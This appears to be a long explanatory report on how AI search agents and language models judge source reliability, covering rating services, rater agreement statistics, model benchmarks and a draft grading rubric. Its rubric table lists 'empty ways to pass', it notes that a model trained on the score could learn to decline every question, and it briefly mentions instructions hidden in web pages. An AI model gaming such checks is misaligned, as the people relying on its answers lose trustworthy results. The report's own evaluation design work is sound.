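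On the second question, the standards disagree mainly about the preprint. Wikipedia's medical rules would exclude it. A fact-checker would follow the newspaper's link to it and discover that the headline leaves out the placebo group, which improved by three days compared with the treated group's four.

The CRAAP checklist has no rule for weighing its criteria, so it produces a tie on each question. For example, the preprint is newer, but the review has passed peer review. The librarians' Framework breaks both ties, because Larkfield is the authority on what it announced and the reviewers have better evidence on whether the drug works.

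The press release is weak evidence on the second question because Larkfield might well have issued it even if the drug were useless. Suppose the company would publish such a release 90% of the time if the drug works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The release is then 1.5 times as likely if the drug works, which would raise a reader's belief that it works only from 30% to 39%. The newspaper story adds nothing if it just repeats the release. Three of the four pages report the same halving, but all three depend on one trial.

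The preprint's confidence interval is four times as wide as the review's. The standard way to combine such estimates is to weight each by the inverse square of its interval's width, so the preprint gets a sixteenth of the review's weight. Including the preprint raises the estimated benefit from 0.50 to 0.53 days a month. A good answer would be that the drug seems to help slightly, by about half a day a month on average, and that the new trial is too small to change that estimate much.

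### A draft rubric

These choices lead to a rubric with eight criteria. A system can satisfy each one in a known way without doing the work it is meant to check.

| Criterion | Origin | Observable test | Empty way to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit: the main sources have the expertise the question needs | Librarians' Framework | The agent records what it needs before searching, and its main citations match | Describe the need so loosely that any page meets it |
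| Support: the cited page backs the claim | Wikipedia's verifiability policy | A grader can find the passage | Make a claim so vague that the page must support it |
| Interests: the agent knows who is behind an unfamiliar source | Fact-checkers' lateral reading | The search log shows pages outside the publisher's site, and the answer mentions any relevant interest | Run the search and ignore the result |
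| Origin: the agent traces key claims to where they began | Fact-checkers | The log reaches the original, or shows where the trail ended | Cite the original without opening it |
| Independence: copies count once | Wikipedia's rule on agency stories | Confidence stays the same when a grader adds copies to the results | Treat reworded copies as separate sources |
| Stakes: riskier claims need stronger evidence | Librarians' Framework and Wikipedia's medical rules | Given the same evidence, the wording is more cautious when an error would do more harm | Add "consult a professional" to every answer |
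| Attribution: the user knows who makes a doubtful claim | Wikipedia's rule on opinion columns | The sentence names the source and any interest that matters | Write "reports suggest" |
| Abstention: the answer admits when the evidence is too weak | Wikipedia's option to have no article, adapted for a system that must reply | When a grader removes the good pages, the answer changes and explains what is missing | Decline every hard question |

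If an answer's main citation doesn't support its claim, that failure should cap the answer's score. Under a plain average, it could still score 88% by passing the other seven criteria. The other criteria can have weights that depend on the question, much as graders use weighted rubrics in DRAGUN, a TREC test on assessing news articles.

Several of the tests compare two versions of the same task, because a single polished answer reveals little about how a model reached it. A test of abstention, for example, needs both questions that have good answers and questions that don't, or a system that always declines will get full marks. Such pairs matter even more if a developer uses the score as a reward in training, because the model can learn shortcuts like always declining.

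Asking a model how it judges sources can't replace these tests. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two kinds of source was more credible, then compared the replies with how the models had resolved conflicts between sources. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the models had acted on. Checking only whether a model's answers are correct isn't enough either. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy reflected changes in a source's credibility, but its confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigned to words, did not reliably reflect them.

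The rubric also needs testing. A developer can use it to score answers already known to be right or wrong, and check whether high-scoring answers are right more often than low-scoring answers to the same questions. A criterion that makes no difference to accuracy is worth keeping only if it helps users in some other way.

### Should a model ignore who published a text?

A rival view is that a capable model should weigh the evidence in a text and ignore who published it. Students rely on reputation because they can't assess a clinical trial themselves, but a model often can. Reputations can also be misleading, as they were when leading doctors rejected the bacterial explanation of ulcers. And the quality of an argument doesn't depend on how well known the person making it is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a case in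 which the model should give the same score to two students who submit the same proof under different names.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports evidence that information about authors can distort a model's judgement. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. With no author given, average agreement was above 90%. When the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek Reasoner scored one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China", reasoning that someone from China should hold the opposite view.

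That is a serious failure, but the models were rating agreement with opinions rather than the accuracy of factual reports. An anonymous author's nationality is also very different from a publisher's record of errors. The experiment shows that models can misuse a label, but not whether better labels would help them.

The rival view is right about claims the model can fully check. Once the model has verified every step of a proof, the author's reputation adds no further evidence. In the migraine example, the model can subtract the placebo group's improvement from the drug group's, and Larkfield's funding doesn't change the result.

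But the model can't check from the text whether the 120 patients existed or kept accurate diaries. A careful fabricator could write the same preprint as an honest researcher. The useful evidence is the researchers' past work, whether anyone else has seen the data, and what the researchers would lose if someone caught them cheating.

An accurate text can still mislead because of what its publisher leaves out. Suppose a company runs five trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed. The chance that at least one does is about 23%. If the company publishes only one apparently successful trial, every number in the paper may be correct, and a reader who ignores the publisher has no reason to ask about the other four.

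A capable model can detect some false claims from their content alone, such as impossible statistics or statements that conflict with its training data. This helps with clumsy fabrications and familiar subjects, but much less with new events, where a plausible falsehood looks like any other report. In their experiment, Schuster's team made both versions of each fact equally plausible, so the source was the only relevant evidence available to the models.

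Most of the dispute is about what counts as evidence. A fact about a publisher counts if it affects how likely the publisher would be to make the claim if the claim were false. The publisher's record on the subject, its funding and its access to the events all meet that test, but its nationality alone usually doesn't. Popularity is doubtful evidence, though all 13 of the models preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

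An agent can get the benefits of both views by reading in two passes. It first assesses the argument with the publisher's name hidden and lists the claims it can't check. Then it learns who published the text and adjusts its confidence in those claims only. A tester can check whether this works by swapping the names of publishers or funders. For example, naming a different funder may change how much the agent trusts the trial data, but the agent's arithmetic should stay the same.

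### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. OpenAI doesn't explain in that passage what makes a source reliable.

OpenAI is more specific about uncertainty. It asks for more caution when an error could do serious harm, and it ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This favors abstaining over giving a wrong answer, but which answers are wrong isn't known in advance. Without numbers for how much better or worse each outcome is, the ranking can't determine how likely an answer must be to be right before the model gives it.

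In one of OpenAI's examples, which covers attribution, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and neither company has confirmed anything. The model should describe what reports suggest and add that there is no official confirmation, without stating the reason as fact or dismissing the question as speculation. The draft rubric would also require it to name the reports.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its models, asks Claude to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Anthropic also says it might write more specific guidelines on weighting search results. It may use some guidelines in training without publishing them widely, so outsiders can't tell from the constitution how detailed its standard for sources is.

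The two companies differ in how they treat established opinion. When a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI wants its models to give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as they did over ulcers in the early 1980s. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. That would have helped with ulcers, but it could do harm if Claude put too much trust in its reading of a weak study.

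Both companies also separate trusting a page's factual claims from following its instructions. OpenAI's remark that "a random web page should not be trusted at all" is only about instructions hidden in a page. A model can rely on a good newspaper's report of an election and still ignore an instruction in the article to recommend a product.

These documents describe goals, and both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their models might not always meet them. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

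Even an answer that the October 2025 version presents as good would lose points under the draft rubric. A user asks for the population of Paraguay, and the model searches the web and replies that it is about 6,972,807 as of January 2025, citing United Nations data as reworked by the statistics website Worldometer. OpenAI marks the alternative answer, 6,109,644 from the 2022 census, as a violation because it is probably out of date. But the Worldometer figure is 14% higher than the census figure, far more than two or three years of ordinary population growth could explain. The sources must differ in something besides the date, and a careful agent would open the original UN data and tell the user about the conflict.

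## Getting reliability labels from lists, people and models

To test the draft rubric or train a model on it, a developer needs sources already labelled as reliable or unreliable. These labels can come from rating services, which grade whole outlets, from paid human raters, who usually grade one page at a time, or from language models, which can do either.

| | Rating services | Human raters | Language models |
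|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Thousands of news sites, but few companies, blogs or journals | Any page, as far as the budget stretches | Any page, though models know little about obscure publishers |
| Agreement | Good on which outlets are better, weaker on where to draw the line | Varies with training, and is low on middling pages | Models agree with one another more than with experts |
| Cost | A licence fee, or nothing for the free lists | Minutes of paid work per page | Usually pennies per page or less |
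| Openness | Published criteria, but a licence may forbid publishing the scores | The developer can publish the instructions and every vote | Anyone can rerun the prompt, but the reasons are hard to trace |
| Likely bias | One organisation's idea of good journalism | The opinions of whoever signed up | Opinions and ratings absorbed from training text |

### What the rating services measure

NewsGuard, an American company, licenses its ratings of news sites to advertisers, researchers, AI developers and others. The company says in *News Reliability Ratings* that it covers more than 35,000 sources. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, its analysts, who are trained journalists, check each site against nine pass-or-fail criteria.

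| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
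| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact details or biographies | 5 |

Before publishing a rating, NewsGuard asks for comment from any site that seems to have failed a criterion. Senior editors and the co-chief executives then review the result. NewsGuard considers a site unreliable if it scores below 60. It used to show browser users a green mark for scores of 60 or more and a red one for lower scores. It now shows the score itself, as its *Note to Users* announced, and sorts scores into five bands. The boundary between "credible with exceptions" and "proceed with caution" is still 60. NewsGuard last updated its criteria on 14 April 2026.

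The points reward good practice as well as accuracy, which can produce odd results. A site that published nothing false would score 55, which NewsGuard rates as unreliable, if it never issued corrections, mixed news with opinion, and didn't label its advertising or name its owner or editor. A site that failed only the top two criteria, because it kept publishing serious falsehoods, would score 60 and count as credible with exceptions, though in practice it would probably fail the corrections criterion too. NewsGuard concedes that an excellent site in a dangerous country may lose five points for withholding its reporters' names to protect them.

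Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a smaller service that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015, publishes its ratings free online. Its reviewers grade an outlet's political bias and factual reporting separately. For factual reporting, they consider failed fact-checks, the quality of the outlet's sources, how open it is about who runs it, and whether it leaves out important information. They score factual reporting on a ten-point scale where higher is worse, and *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* notes that 7 or more counts as "low" or "very low".

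MBFC also gives each outlet an overall credibility rating, which takes the outlet's political bias into account. A strongly partisan outlet can therefore rate lower than a neutral one with the same record of accuracy. Wikipedia's editors don't disqualify a source for bias, so a developer who wants to follow them should use MBFC's factual reporting grade instead.

### How closely the lists agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of expert ratings that together cover 11,520 websites. NewsGuard rated 8,178 of them and MBFC 3,216, while a panel of professional fact-checkers rated only 60. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated.

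The Iffy index was hard to compare with the other five sets because it lists only unreliable sites. The researchers counted every site missing from it as reliable, so the conspiracy site whatdoesitmean.com got full marks on Iffy despite a zero from the fact-checkers. The researchers also merged the sets into one combined score, whose lowest correlation with any of the six was 0.43, or 0.67 without Iffy.

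A high correlation means that raters put outlets in a similar order, but they may still disagree about which ones are good enough. On a common scale of 0 to 100, Fox News scored 57 from NewsGuard and 61 from Ad Fontes Media, another rating company, so a cut-off at 60 makes the network unreliable on one list and reliable on the other. With the same cut-off, 80% of the sites rated by the fact-checkers would count as unreliable, but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes, partly because the two had chosen different kinds of site. Raters also disagree widely about some outlets. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, got 75 from MBFC and 3 from the fact-checkers.

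Lin and colleagues think the agreement suggests that the differences in quality are real, since the raters used different criteria, but they note that combining the ratings can't remove a bias that all the raters share. The raters are also not fully independent, because the Iffy index takes its judgements from MBFC. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* pools existing ratings of 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries, which widens coverage but adds no new evidence about any outlet.

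A shared assumption can make raters much less accurate without reducing their agreement. Suppose two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.7. In one case, 70% of the variation in each rater's scores comes from the outlets' accuracy and 30% from that rater's own mistakes. In another, 30% comes from accuracy, 30% from the rater's own mistakes, and 40% from a preference the raters share, perhaps for outlets that look like traditional newspapers. If these influences are unrelated to one another, the raters agree equally well in both cases, but each rater's correlation with accuracy is 0.84 in the first and 0.55 in the second. Averaging many such raters would cancel out their individual mistakes, raising the correlation with accuracy toward 1 in the first case but only to about 0.65 in the second.

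### The fight over NewsGuard

Rating services can also lose customers or face investigation because of their ratings. NewsGuard's dispute with the US government began with accusations of political bias. In November 2024 Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission accused it of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts of conservative media and seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass.

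U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018. The FTC later approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, on terms that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026. In April the FTC dropped its demand for records, after three more advertising companies had accepted similar terms. A judge refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in October the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about irreparable harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

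In its competition case, the FTC alleges that advertising agencies used their trade associations to agree on common standards, under which sites carrying "misinformation" risked losing advertising revenue, as MediaPost's *FTC: Dentsu, Publicis, WPP To Discontinue 'Brand Safety' Standards* reports. The FTC also denies retaliating against NewsGuard. NewsGuard (2026) replies in its complaint that the government has no business deciding the right balance of private expression.

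Neither argument depends on whether the ratings are accurate. Agencies could collude illegally using perfectly accurate ratings, and the Constitution protects journalism that gets many things wrong. A court could therefore decide the whole case without telling an AI developer whether to trust the labels.

NewsGuard answers the charge of bias by saying that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) records that in 2020 NewsGuard gave Fox News a green mark and the left-wing *Daily Kos* a red one. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* describes research in which small, highly partisan sites scored badly because they tended to lack editorial practices and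 transparency. This is good evidence that NewsGuard applies its criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that they are the right criteria, since an outlet without a corrections page could still be accurate.

Secrecy may be the more practical problem for developers. NewsGuard let Lin and colleagues publish only five example ratings and required them to leave its scores out of the combined ratings they released. If a developer trains a system on NewsGuard's scores under similar terms, outsiders can't check the labels.

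### Paying people to judge pages

Google employs thousands of people through contractors to judge search results. Its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, which run to about 180 pages, ask raters to grade a page's quality from "lowest" to "highest" and, as a separate task, how well a result meets the user's need. This separates reliability from relevance, which the CRAAP test combines. The guidelines also set higher standards for pages about health, money or safety, where a mistake can do serious harm.

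Much of the quality grade depends on lateral reading. Google tells raters to find out what independent sources say about a site and its authors, and suggests searches that exclude the site's own pages. If a site's description of itself conflicts with reputable outside sources, raters should believe the outside sources. Finding nothing about a small organisation shouldn't count against its site.

Google uses these ratings to compare versions of its search system, for example by checking whether a proposed change puts better pages near the top. It says the ratings don't directly change any page's position. This is a sensible way to use expensive labels, because a few thousand careful judgements can be enough to tell which of two systems is better, even though they cover almost none of the web.

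Untrained volunteers may be much less useful. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues asked 50 Italian adults to judge news sites. Each person chose and ranked five criteria from a list of six, read a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. On the 27 sites in the main comparison, their verdicts bore almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Participants paid more attention to tone and writing style than to ownership, which most ranked low or ignored.

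A group's average rating can be more reliable than one person's. Jennifer Allen's team found that professional fact-checkers agreed only moderately when rating articles, and also asked ordinary Americans to rate the same articles' headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Balance helps because opposing political biases partly cancel out, but biases that both sides share remain.

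### When 92% agreement is poor

Developers who pay for human labels usually have two people label some of the same items, to see whether they agree. The simple percentage can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, measures how much of the possible improvement over luck the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

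A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented sets of 100 pages. In both, the raters disagree about eight pages, and each rater calls four of those eight reliable.

| | Mostly reliable pages | An even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "reliable" | 91 | 46 |
| Both say "unreliable" | 1 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 92% | 92% |
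| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

In the mostly reliable set, each rater labels 95% of the pages "reliable". Two people labeling pages at random at that rate would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The real raters beat this by only 1.5 points out of a possible 9.5, so kappa falls to about 0.16.

The low figure reflects a real lack of evidence rather than a quirk of the formula. Each rater flagged five pages as unreliable, but they had only one in common, so nobody could tell from this sample whether the raters can recognise an unreliable page. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, is calculated on the assumption that little agreement is due to luck when one label dominates, and it is 0.91 for the same raters. A developer could make the labels look terrible or excellent by quoting only one of these figures.

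The remedy is to add pages that are likely to be bad, and to report separately for each label how often the raters agree. In the mostly reliable set, when one rater says "unreliable", the other agrees only 20% of the time. But a sample with extra bad pages can't show how often a system will raise false alarms on the ordinary web, where bad pages may be rarer.

### Asking models to rate outlets

Loru and colleagues also tested six models on 2,286 English-language news sites, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 as reliable and the rest as unreliable. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, received the text of each homepage but no definition of reliability. They flagged between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini labelled 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick labelled 35% unreliable.

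The researchers also compared the models with MBFC's ratings on 916 sites. Accuracy was often above 90% for sites MBFC rated high or low, but the models differed widely on those it rated medium. GPT-4o mini labeled 75% of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. This is partly because the models had to choose between two labels, neither of which suits a middling outlet.

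About half of the test sites were unreliable, so the results overstate how useful these models would be on a collection with few unreliable sites. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outlets are unreliable. A model that caught 97% of the unreliable outlets and wrongly flagged 32% of the reliable ones would flag 97 outlets correctly and 288 incorrectly, so about three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

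Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models also rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues attribute this to training data in which extreme right-wing language often appears alongside misinformation, so the models penalise legitimate conservative journalism for similar wording. They don't think it shows partisan preferences in the models. Whatever the cause, a reliable conservative outlet that a model rejects is left out of the answer. The comparison also can't reveal any political bias in NewsGuard's own ratings, because it treats them as correct.

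Other tests found a similar tilt. Yang and Menczer (2023), in a later version of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models only the addresses of 7,523 news sites. All nine were biased towards liberal sources relative to expert ratings. Telling a model to answer as a political independent brought its ratings closer to the experts'. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three models with surveys of the public. All three rated American outlets most like people on the centre-left did, but the pattern for German outlets was more mixed.

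Ratings from the models Yang and Menczer tested had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. A developer who takes a majority vote of several models will therefore get fewer random errors but keep most of the shared ones. The larger models often declined to rate obscure sites, while the smaller ones guessed and made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Prama and Islam's *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* found the same split between refusal and error, even for the country's 20 most popular outlets.

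### Word association or memory

Loru and colleagues argue that models may match expert ratings by relying on associations between words instead of checking evidence. They asked each model to explain its verdicts with keywords. The models gave words associated with neutrality and transparency for reliable sites, and words such as "conspiracy" and "misinformation" for unreliable ones. The terms the models picked out from the unreliable sites' homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state".

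The keywords only weakly support that conclusion, because a human expert who had checked a site and found conspiracy theories would use the same words to describe it. Schuster and colleagues also compared models' stated and actual preferences and found that models don't always act on the reasons they give. To show that the words caused the verdicts, someone would have to change a page's vocabulary without changing its factual claims and see whether the verdict changed.

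A second result suggests that memory matters at least as much. When the researchers gave the models only a site's address, Gemini's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. A model that sees only an address can't be reacting to the words on the page, so it must be recalling something about the outlet or guessing from its name.

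A model can reasonably draw on what it remembers of an outlet's reputation, just as the fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study drew on what they already knew about publishers. This becomes a problem if the model remembers the ratings that researchers use to test it. Wenzel Neves and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that 1.8% of the explanations from one model, GPT-OSS 120B, named a rating source from the study, such as MBFC or AllSides. The true share could be higher, since a model can use a rating without mentioning it.

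One way to keep a model from relying on its memory of an outlet is to hide the outlet's name. For *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites and had Llama 3.3 judge them without giving it their sources. The model searched the web for evidence on whether each article was accurate, and also looked for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. A simple decision tree, trained on MBFC's labels, then used the accuracy verdicts to predict each site's factual reporting grade. It got 90% of sites right, or 95% when recent articles counted for more. For 60 of the sites, all the articles were newer than the model, and it couldn't identify the publishers from the text.

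These results suggest that models can do more than repeat reputations. The researchers also tried an adapted version of the method in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, which uses questions based on fact-checkers' criteria to draw on what a model learned about an outlet in training. This method was right for 85% of sites, and most of its errors were on the 30 sites that had appeared after the model's release and so were not in its training data.

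But the method did worse on the rarer grades than the 95% figure suggests, since its F1 score was only 0.80 when averaged equally across the five grades. The 95% may also be inflated, because the search for evidence could have turned up the original article or a fact-check that named the outlet. And the decision tree learned from MBFC's ratings, so the test shows that MBFC's grades can be predicted from an outlet's articles, not that they are right.

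None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes. Better models would not solve the problem of shared assumptions, though, because a model that reproduced NewsGuard's ratings perfectly would also reproduce their errors.

### Where to spend the human effort

The sensible plan that takes the least work is to use existing lists for outlets on which they clearly agree, and have people review the rest. If a source scores 57 on one list and 61 on another, someone needs to check its record on the subject in question. An outlet like Common Dreams also needs this check, because its raters disagree widely and why they disagree may be more informative than the average of their scores.

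Models are more useful for narrow questions than for overall verdicts. *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers* (2024) found that a model's labels agreed with those of human annotators on what type of news an article was, whether it opened with facts and whether it attacked someone. Agreement was only fair on bias and sensational language. A person can also check a narrow label quickly against the passage, while a verdict of "unreliable" is much harder to check.

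Some labels also have to come from checking claims, or the whole collection will rest on reputation. A developer could hide the outlets' names and have people check 50 factual claims from each of 40 outlets, or 2,000 claims. Fifty claims per outlet are too few to rank the outlets, because one that got 90% right would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If the developer divided the outlets by rating into four groups of ten, each group would have 500 claims and a margin of under three points, provided the errors weren't concentrated in a few outlets. That would be enough to tell whether highly rated outlets are more accurate, and roughly by how much.

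## Testing whether a model can judge sources

After labelling sources by reliability, a developer can test whether a model prefers the reliable ones. This is hard to test on the live web, because the model may already know the answer and nobody may be sure which page is right. Researchers therefore run controlled tests, in which they write or choose the documents and decide the correct response in advance.

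### Invented facts in good and bad sources

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) built one of the simplest tests of whether a model can judge sources, the Synthetic Media Literacy Test. They invented 600 US government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and gave each a made-up number, such as an agency's budget. GPT-4o then wrote documents about them in the styles of seven sources: *Encyclopedia Britannica*, *The New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and a rambling conspiracy text of "unknown" origin. Each document had a matching web address. Since none of these subjects exist, a model that gives the made-up number must have taken it from a document.

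The test has three tasks. Each prompt includes an instruction to ignore untrustworthy sources, and irrelevant web pages surround the relevant documents.

- **Ignore a dubious source.** Only a bad source answers the question, so the model should say that it doesn't know.
- **Resolve a contradiction.** A good and a bad source give slightly different numbers, and the model should use the good one's.
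- **Filter a summary.** A good and a bad source each contain a fact that the other lacks, and the model should leave out the bad one's.

The table gives error rates when the bad source was the conspiracy text and the good one, where there was one, was *Britannica*.

| Model | Ignore a dubious source | Resolve a contradiction | Filter a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
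| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 could tell *Britannica* from the conspiracy text and almost always chose *Britannica*, though its error rate rose to 27.7% when Wikipedia was the good source. But when it had only the conspiracy text, it repeated the number every time. It seems to have ranked sources without requiring a minimum level of reliability. That is a serious weakness in a system that searches the web, because in a data void it may find a weak page and nothing better.

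The models could also describe the difference between reliable and unreliable sources without acting on it. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction is creative writing, not a factual source. It then wrote that the invented agency may run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which only the fan fiction had mentioned. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models that reason before answering generally did better, apparently because they could refer back to their own verdicts on the sources, but that Gemini tended to lose track of its warnings as its reasoning went on.

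Some of the errors are debatable. The first task counts every reply except an abstention as a mistake, so a model would presumably be marked wrong for answering "a fan fiction story puts the budget at $9.5 billion", even though that reply is accurate and might be useful. The four models other than Llama included facts from Reddit in 57% to 87% of their summaries, but Ahdritz and Kleiman themselves class Reddit as potentially trustworthy, and a sensible person might use a Reddit post with attribution.

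The test also gives models two easy cues: encyclopedia entries and short stories differ in style, and all the named sources are famous. To see how much the writing style mattered, Ahdritz and Kleiman took 413 pairs of real news articles on the same events, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted conflicting trivia, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate on these articles was 28.8%, up from an average of 20.3% on the invented documents, and Gemini's was 24.0%, up from 9.3%. Gemini often replied that it didn't know. When asked to explain, it usually said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, even though it hadn't used that article.

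Neither version tests how a model handles an unfamiliar publisher, so a model could get full marks by memorising the reputations of a handful of websites.

### Newer models and impossible statistics

The SMeL scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the best models tested date from the first half of 2025. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap in six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. These models are considerably newer, though they are no longer the strongest either. Their experiment tested whether models detect bad evidence, not bad publishers.

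The models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source, such as an analyst, disagreed with the rest. In some versions, that source described a sensible method and gave valid statistics. In others, the source described the same method but gave impossible statistics. In one of these, the source reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, which should give one about four points wide.

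Pradhan and Goley measured how far the analyst pulled the model's estimate away from the other sources:

weight = (model's estimate − others' average) ÷ (analyst's estimate − others' average)

Suppose the others average 82% and the analyst says 49%. A model that answers 60% has moved 22 of the 33 points towards the analyst, which is a weight of 0.67. Opus 4.5's average weight was 0.67 when the analyst's statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid.

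Opus 4.5 had the knowledge to catch the error. When the researchers showed it only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, it identified the impossible interval every time, and the other five models did so at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the three Claude models questioned the interval in only 15% to 29% of their reasoning, and even then they endorsed the analyst about half the time or more. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that something seemed off about the interval, then decided to give the analyst's figures "significant weight".

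But the models mostly lacked the knowledge to spot one of the errors, an impossible p-value in a marketing example. No model recognised it more than 23% of the time, even with nothing else to read.

Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check the statistics, and concluded that this only made the models sceptical of everything. The figures for the stronger models are more encouraging than that conclusion. The table shows how much weight each model gave the analyst.

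| Model and instruction | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no extra instruction | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Opus 4.5, told to verify each source's statistics | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Opus 4.5, given a checklist of the exact errors | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4, no extra instruction | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4, told to verify each source's statistics | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4, given a checklist of the exact errors | 0.26 | 0.54 |

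Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that the checklist is unrealistic because a developer rarely knows which errors to expect. But the general instruction to verify statistics lowered Opus 4.5's trust in the bad evidence much more than its trust in the good evidence. The same instruction had little effect on the smaller open model Qwen 32B, and the checklist made Qwen trust the impossible statistics more.

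These results suggest that a system should assess each source separately before combining them. It would need to act only on specific flaws, though, because in the separate reviews all six models also found something to criticise in every valid claim.

### Asking what a fact-checker would ask

In these experiments, the researchers chose what the model read, but a fact-checker has to work out what to look for. TREC, a series of search evaluations, began testing this skill in 2024 in its Lateral Reading track. *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the organisers, describes how the track worked.

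For each of 50 news articles, every system wrote ten questions that a reader should ask. Six professional assessors graded the questions from −1 for "flawed" to 4 for "excellent". The best of the 19 entries used GPT-4o and averaged 2.8. Only its team specifically prompted the model to question the credibility of the people and organisations in the article.

On the three easiest articles, the assessors rated about 80% of the questions very good or excellent. These articles quoted many experts and institutions, so a system could do well by asking whether each was credible. On the three hardest, fewer than 20% of the questions got those grades. One question about an article on the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen was whether the Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial law, effectively encourages whistleblowers. That is on topic, but the answer wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust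 the article.

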